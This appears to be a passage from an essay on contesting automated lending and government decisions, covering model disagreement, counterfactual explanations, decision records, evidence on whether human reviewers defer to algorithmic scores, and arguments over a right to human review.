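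A person challenging an irrelevant factor may need evidence about both the factor and themselves. Several employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, after he took a personality test. Besides knowing that the test had decided the outcome, he had to connect his low score to the disorder and show that the disorder did not affect his work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him do this, but another applicant with the same score might not have any.

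Freiesleben and colleagues mostly leave this ground aside, because they judge deciders only by the deciders' own aims. By that standard, the generic-brand factor passes if it predicts default, and a reviewer told only to avoid defaults has no authority to reject it.

Freiesleben and colleagues do treat disagreement between equally good models as a ground for reversal. Take the earlier split, in which 140 of the lender's 250 good models would refuse the woman and 110 would approve her. If refusing her is the right reading of her file, 110 models get it wrong, or 44%. If approving her is right, 140 get it wrong, or 56%. So whichever is right:

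chance that a randomly chosen good model misjudges her file ≥ the smaller of the two shares = 44%

This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender had no good reason to prefer the model it used. The result also describes how the lender chose a model, and the refusal itself may still have been correct. A near-even split is therefore a strong reason to review her case but a weaker reason to approve her, since the lender could say that an approval would be just as arbitrary. New evidence about her would be a better basis for the decision.

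### Why advice on improving a score may not support an appeal

Lenders can explain a refusal with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result. In Huang and Grote's example, a loan would have been approved if income had been $5,000 higher. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, and they help with recourse, which means learning how to get a better result next time. But recourse starts from the assumption that the refusal was right. An applicant who hears that she needed another $5,000 knows what to aim for, and has no reason yet to think that the lender made a mistake.

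The invented lender's original formula shows the problem. All three of these statements about the woman are true:

- If she had used 47% of her credit limit instead of 60%, the lender would have approved her.
- If she had been in her job for six years instead of four, the lender would have approved her.
- If her file had shown no missed payment, the lender would have approved her.

The first two statements are useful advice. Only the third would lead her to the payment that belongs to somebody else, but the lender can comply with a request for "an explanation" by sending either of the others. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for the practice of choosing whichever explanations suit the decision-maker. Even an honest lender might leave out the third statement, because software that generates counterfactuals usually looks for the smallest change that reverses the result.

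Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, not only the one that requires the smallest change. In their example, Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The second fact gives him a ground for complaint, even though it would be useless as advice because he cannot change his race.

A model might give an applicant the same decision if she were white, or if she were a man, but a better one if she were a white man. A full check therefore has to test changes in combination as well as one at a time, which means three tests for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

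Some explanations reveal an error without showing which decision is wrong. Suppose the lender would approve an applicant whose file is almost identical to the woman's, and that people so alike should get the same answer. Then one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that even when people's intuitions about a decision are correct, a conflict between those intuitions and the usual kinds of explanation shows only that there is an error "somewhere" near their case. Most models have errors somewhere, so such a conflict is weak evidence for overturning any particular decision.

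Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model to find faults. Citron and Pasquale's interactive modelling is similar, but is meant to help people plan ahead. A limit on the number of questions would protect the model and other people's data. Case workers would help, since most people would not know what to ask. A case worker who learned about Behm's medical history could have suggested testing how much the personality test mattered. Huang and Grote leave open how much this help should cost.

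### What a decision record must contain

An appeal also depends on what the decider wrote down at the time. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes ten questions that a record of a decision should answer, seven of which a person needs for a challenge:

- What did someone assert, and who asserted it?
- What material did the decider use?
- Who or what decided?
- Which rule applied, and how?
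- What was the result, and how far does it extend?
- What must stay true for the result to hold?
- On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it?

For the woman, the material would include the missed payment and its source, and the rule would include the version of the formula and the 20% threshold. Another of the ten questions is why the matter was not already settled, and a lender that had trained several models could record any disagreement among them there.

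Brandes applied the ten questions to the form that online platforms use to report their content decisions to an EU database. The form covers four questions fully, two partly and four not at all, including how to challenge the decision. Brandes then examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so the count is rough. The statements concern posts and accounts rather than people who were scored, but a refused borrower who receives a standard phrase has much the same problem.

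Software can check whether a record is complete, but not whether it is true. Brandes shows that a false record can pass every automatic check, and cites a survey in which some practitioners described colleagues falsifying records. A reviewer who reads only the lender's record would not notice that it gave the wrong reason for the decision. To catch the error, the reviewer would need outside evidence, such as the credit bureau's copy of the applicant's file. Unalterable audit trails would prevent later changes to a record, but not a false initial entry.

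### The admissions experiment

Suppose the woman has a good record and a person agrees to reconsider her case. If that person simply follows the score, the lender's chance choice of model also determines the outcome of the review. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human reviewers follow scores in this way, using 19,545 real applications to a selective American university in its 2022 admissions cycle.

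In one study, two models predicted whether a university would admit an applicant. They used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. Their AUCs on held-back applications from the previous cycle were 0.869 and 0.878, respectively. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. A random draw decided which model the score came from, and the officers did not know which it was.

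The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%. If officers followed the scores, these applicants should have been admitted more often when the draw showed the higher one. The university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with their higher score and 4.0% of those shown with their lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.21). It did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened, and there was no clear effect among applicants whom at least one model had rated 9 or 10.

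This experiment is some of the best evidence that human reviewers can stop a model's accidents from affecting the people it scores, because officers were making real admissions decisions. But the results don't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, and the university admitted so few people that this would raise an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter.

Lee and colleagues also cannot tell why the scores made so little difference. Officers may have considered them carefully and discounted small differences, or they may have hardly looked at them. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but that would have happened even if nobody had read the scores, because the models were built to predict the officers' decisions. If officers ignored the scores, accidental variation in them did not affect applicants, but the university also gained little from the models.

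The admissions officers were well placed to judge independently because they had essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide, with no threshold that admitted or rejected anyone. A loan reviewer who sees only the file that produced the score, alongside a 20% threshold and a recommendation to refuse, has much less basis for disagreeing. The result also may not hold when models disagree for other reasons, such as random seeds, because part of the disagreement here came from differences between two years of applicants.

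### When reviewers defer and when they resist

Other studies have found mixed results. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, though they were lenient towards young defendants whatever the score. Staff who screened reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow the software when it showed the wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

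The law scholar Ben Green is much more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He found that most research contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can reliably spot a system's mistakes.

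People who review software's recommendations sometimes follow bad ones and reject good ones. Police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were right about three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Training does not reliably correct excessive trust in software, and explanations can make it worse by convincing people that a wrong recommendation is right.

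Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer doubts about its software by pointing to the official who signs each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. He thinks *Loomis* gave judges contradictory guidance, because a risk score cannot improve sentences if judges may use it only when they would have imposed the same sentence without it.

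The admissions result came after Green's survey and is an exception to its general pattern, but it does not refute him. The choice between two scores did not sway officers, but this does not show that they would have noticed if both were wrong. Together, the studies suggest that reviewers do best when they have their own information about the person and time to use it.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. The aim is to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign each ruling. A referee who disagreed with the draft would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. Those investigations could uncover faults in the software, but disagreeing would take more work than agreeing and would draw attention to the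 referee.

### Few appeals, even when many would succeed

Most rights to human review apply only when someone requests a review. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom do not know about the right or cannot afford to use it. In Michigan, most people whom the MiDAS software flagged for fraud learned of the accusation too late to appeal, and only an audit revealed how many accusations were wrong.

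The share of appeals that succeed can be misleading, as with Idaho's reconsidered budgets and the reversal rates in *Mathews*. A high success rate may mean that the first decisions are bad, that reviewers are thorough, or that only people with strong cases appeal.

The hypothetical lender refuses 340 of every 1,000 applicants, including 175 who would have repaid. Suppose that one in ten of those refused asks for a review, and that the reviewer correctly approves 20 of the 34. The success rate for appeals is 59%, but 155 of the 175 applicants who would have repaid still have no loan. To judge an appeals system, a regulator would need to know how many people appealed and have someone review a random sample of the refused applicants who did not.

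### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

*The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have nevertheless endorsed some version of a right to human review. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) rejects four arguments for giving people such a right against the state.

Huq considers several arguments for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none of them justifies one. One argument is that humans decide more accurately, but he replies that software often makes fewer errors overall on tasks either can do. Another is that people have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons. He doubts that the law values personal participation for its own sake, since defendants normally exercise their right to counsel by having a lawyer speak for them. He also considers whether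 the state owes each person individual, reasoned consideration, and whether automation harms society at large.

Huq would exclude software from decisions that require moral judgement, and from those where nothing measurable corresponds to what the decider wants to know, such as good performance in some jobs. Elsewhere he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his view as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

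One of his examples shows that insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people make the choices, and they found far fewer.

Statistical calibration would not help the woman with her complaint about the other model. Suppose two models each give 100 of 200 applicants a 15% risk of default and the other 100 a 25% risk, and that 15 and 25 people in those groups default. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but they can still put 100 of the applicants in opposite groups. If each model refuses its 25% group, it refuses 50 people whom the other approves. Huq's broader right would have to include some way of dealing with those 100 people.

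Another case that Huq discusses suggests a narrower right to have a human review an automated decision afterwards, rather than make it in the first place. Catherine Taylor lost a chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one official took the trouble to look into it.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process and covering some private decisions as well as public ones. They object that American proposals have relied on audits and impact assessments and largely ignored the individual, and they want this right added to those checks. Systems for handling large numbers of disputes already exist, such as the procedure for disputing a credit card charge, which they study as a model.

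This is compatible with much of what Huq says, because software could still make the first decision. The remaining disagreement is whether a person should be able to demand a review when the system works well overall. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives a reason to allow it, which is that people who cannot learn why a system acted tend to see even its accurate decisions as arbitrary, and a "credible second look" makes them more willing to accept its authority. That may be true, but a polite review that never changed anything might also make people more willing to accept bad decisions. Green's evidence is a reason to ask how often reviewers change a result and whether the changes improve it.

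### Individual appeals and tests of the whole system

Appeals and system-wide tests find different faults.

| Fault | Individual appeal | Test of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else's payment in her file | Finds it if she can see the file | Can estimate how many files contain errors, but will probably miss hers |
| A fact that makes her an exception | Finds it if the reviewer will listen | Misses it, because the fact is not in the data |
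| An irrelevant factor | Finds it only if the lender discloses it | Finds it by changing one fact at a time, but someone must still decide whether it should count |
| Dependence on which model the lender chose | Cannot find it from her file alone | Finds it by training other models |
| A rule that programmers coded wrongly | May look like one odd result | Finds it if a tester tries the right case |

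If a coding mistake wrongly ends benefits for 40 of the 10,000 people in a programme, and 5% of those 40 appeal, the agency will see about two appeals, and different officials will probably handle them months apart. A tester who tries the right case could find the mistake in an afternoon and help all 40. But testing the software won't reveal that a clerk has mixed up two people's files, and only those two people are likely to notice.

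Green would put the main effort into checking systems before anyone uses them. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, give evidence that any human oversight of it works, and get public approval. This would have forced Michigan to defend its fraud software before using it to accuse anyone. But it would do little for a person with an error in her file, since nobody could have known about that error in advance.

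Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that an appeal against one decision can also uncover systemic errors, but only if the agency compares its appeals and doesn't just settle them one by one. If 12 of the lender's 20 successful appeals involved files from the same credit bureau, the lender would have a good reason to check that bureau's other files. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for groups, too, to have rights to contest systems. Sixty borrowers who suspected that their groceries had counted against them could share the cost of an expert none of them could afford alone.

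The lender could also make part of the system-wide test available in each appeal. Once it had trained its 250 models, running one more file through them would take little computing time and would show the reviewer whether the refusal depended on which model the lender had picked. If it did, the woman would have evidence she could not have produced herself, and the reviewer would know that her case needed more than a second look at the same score.
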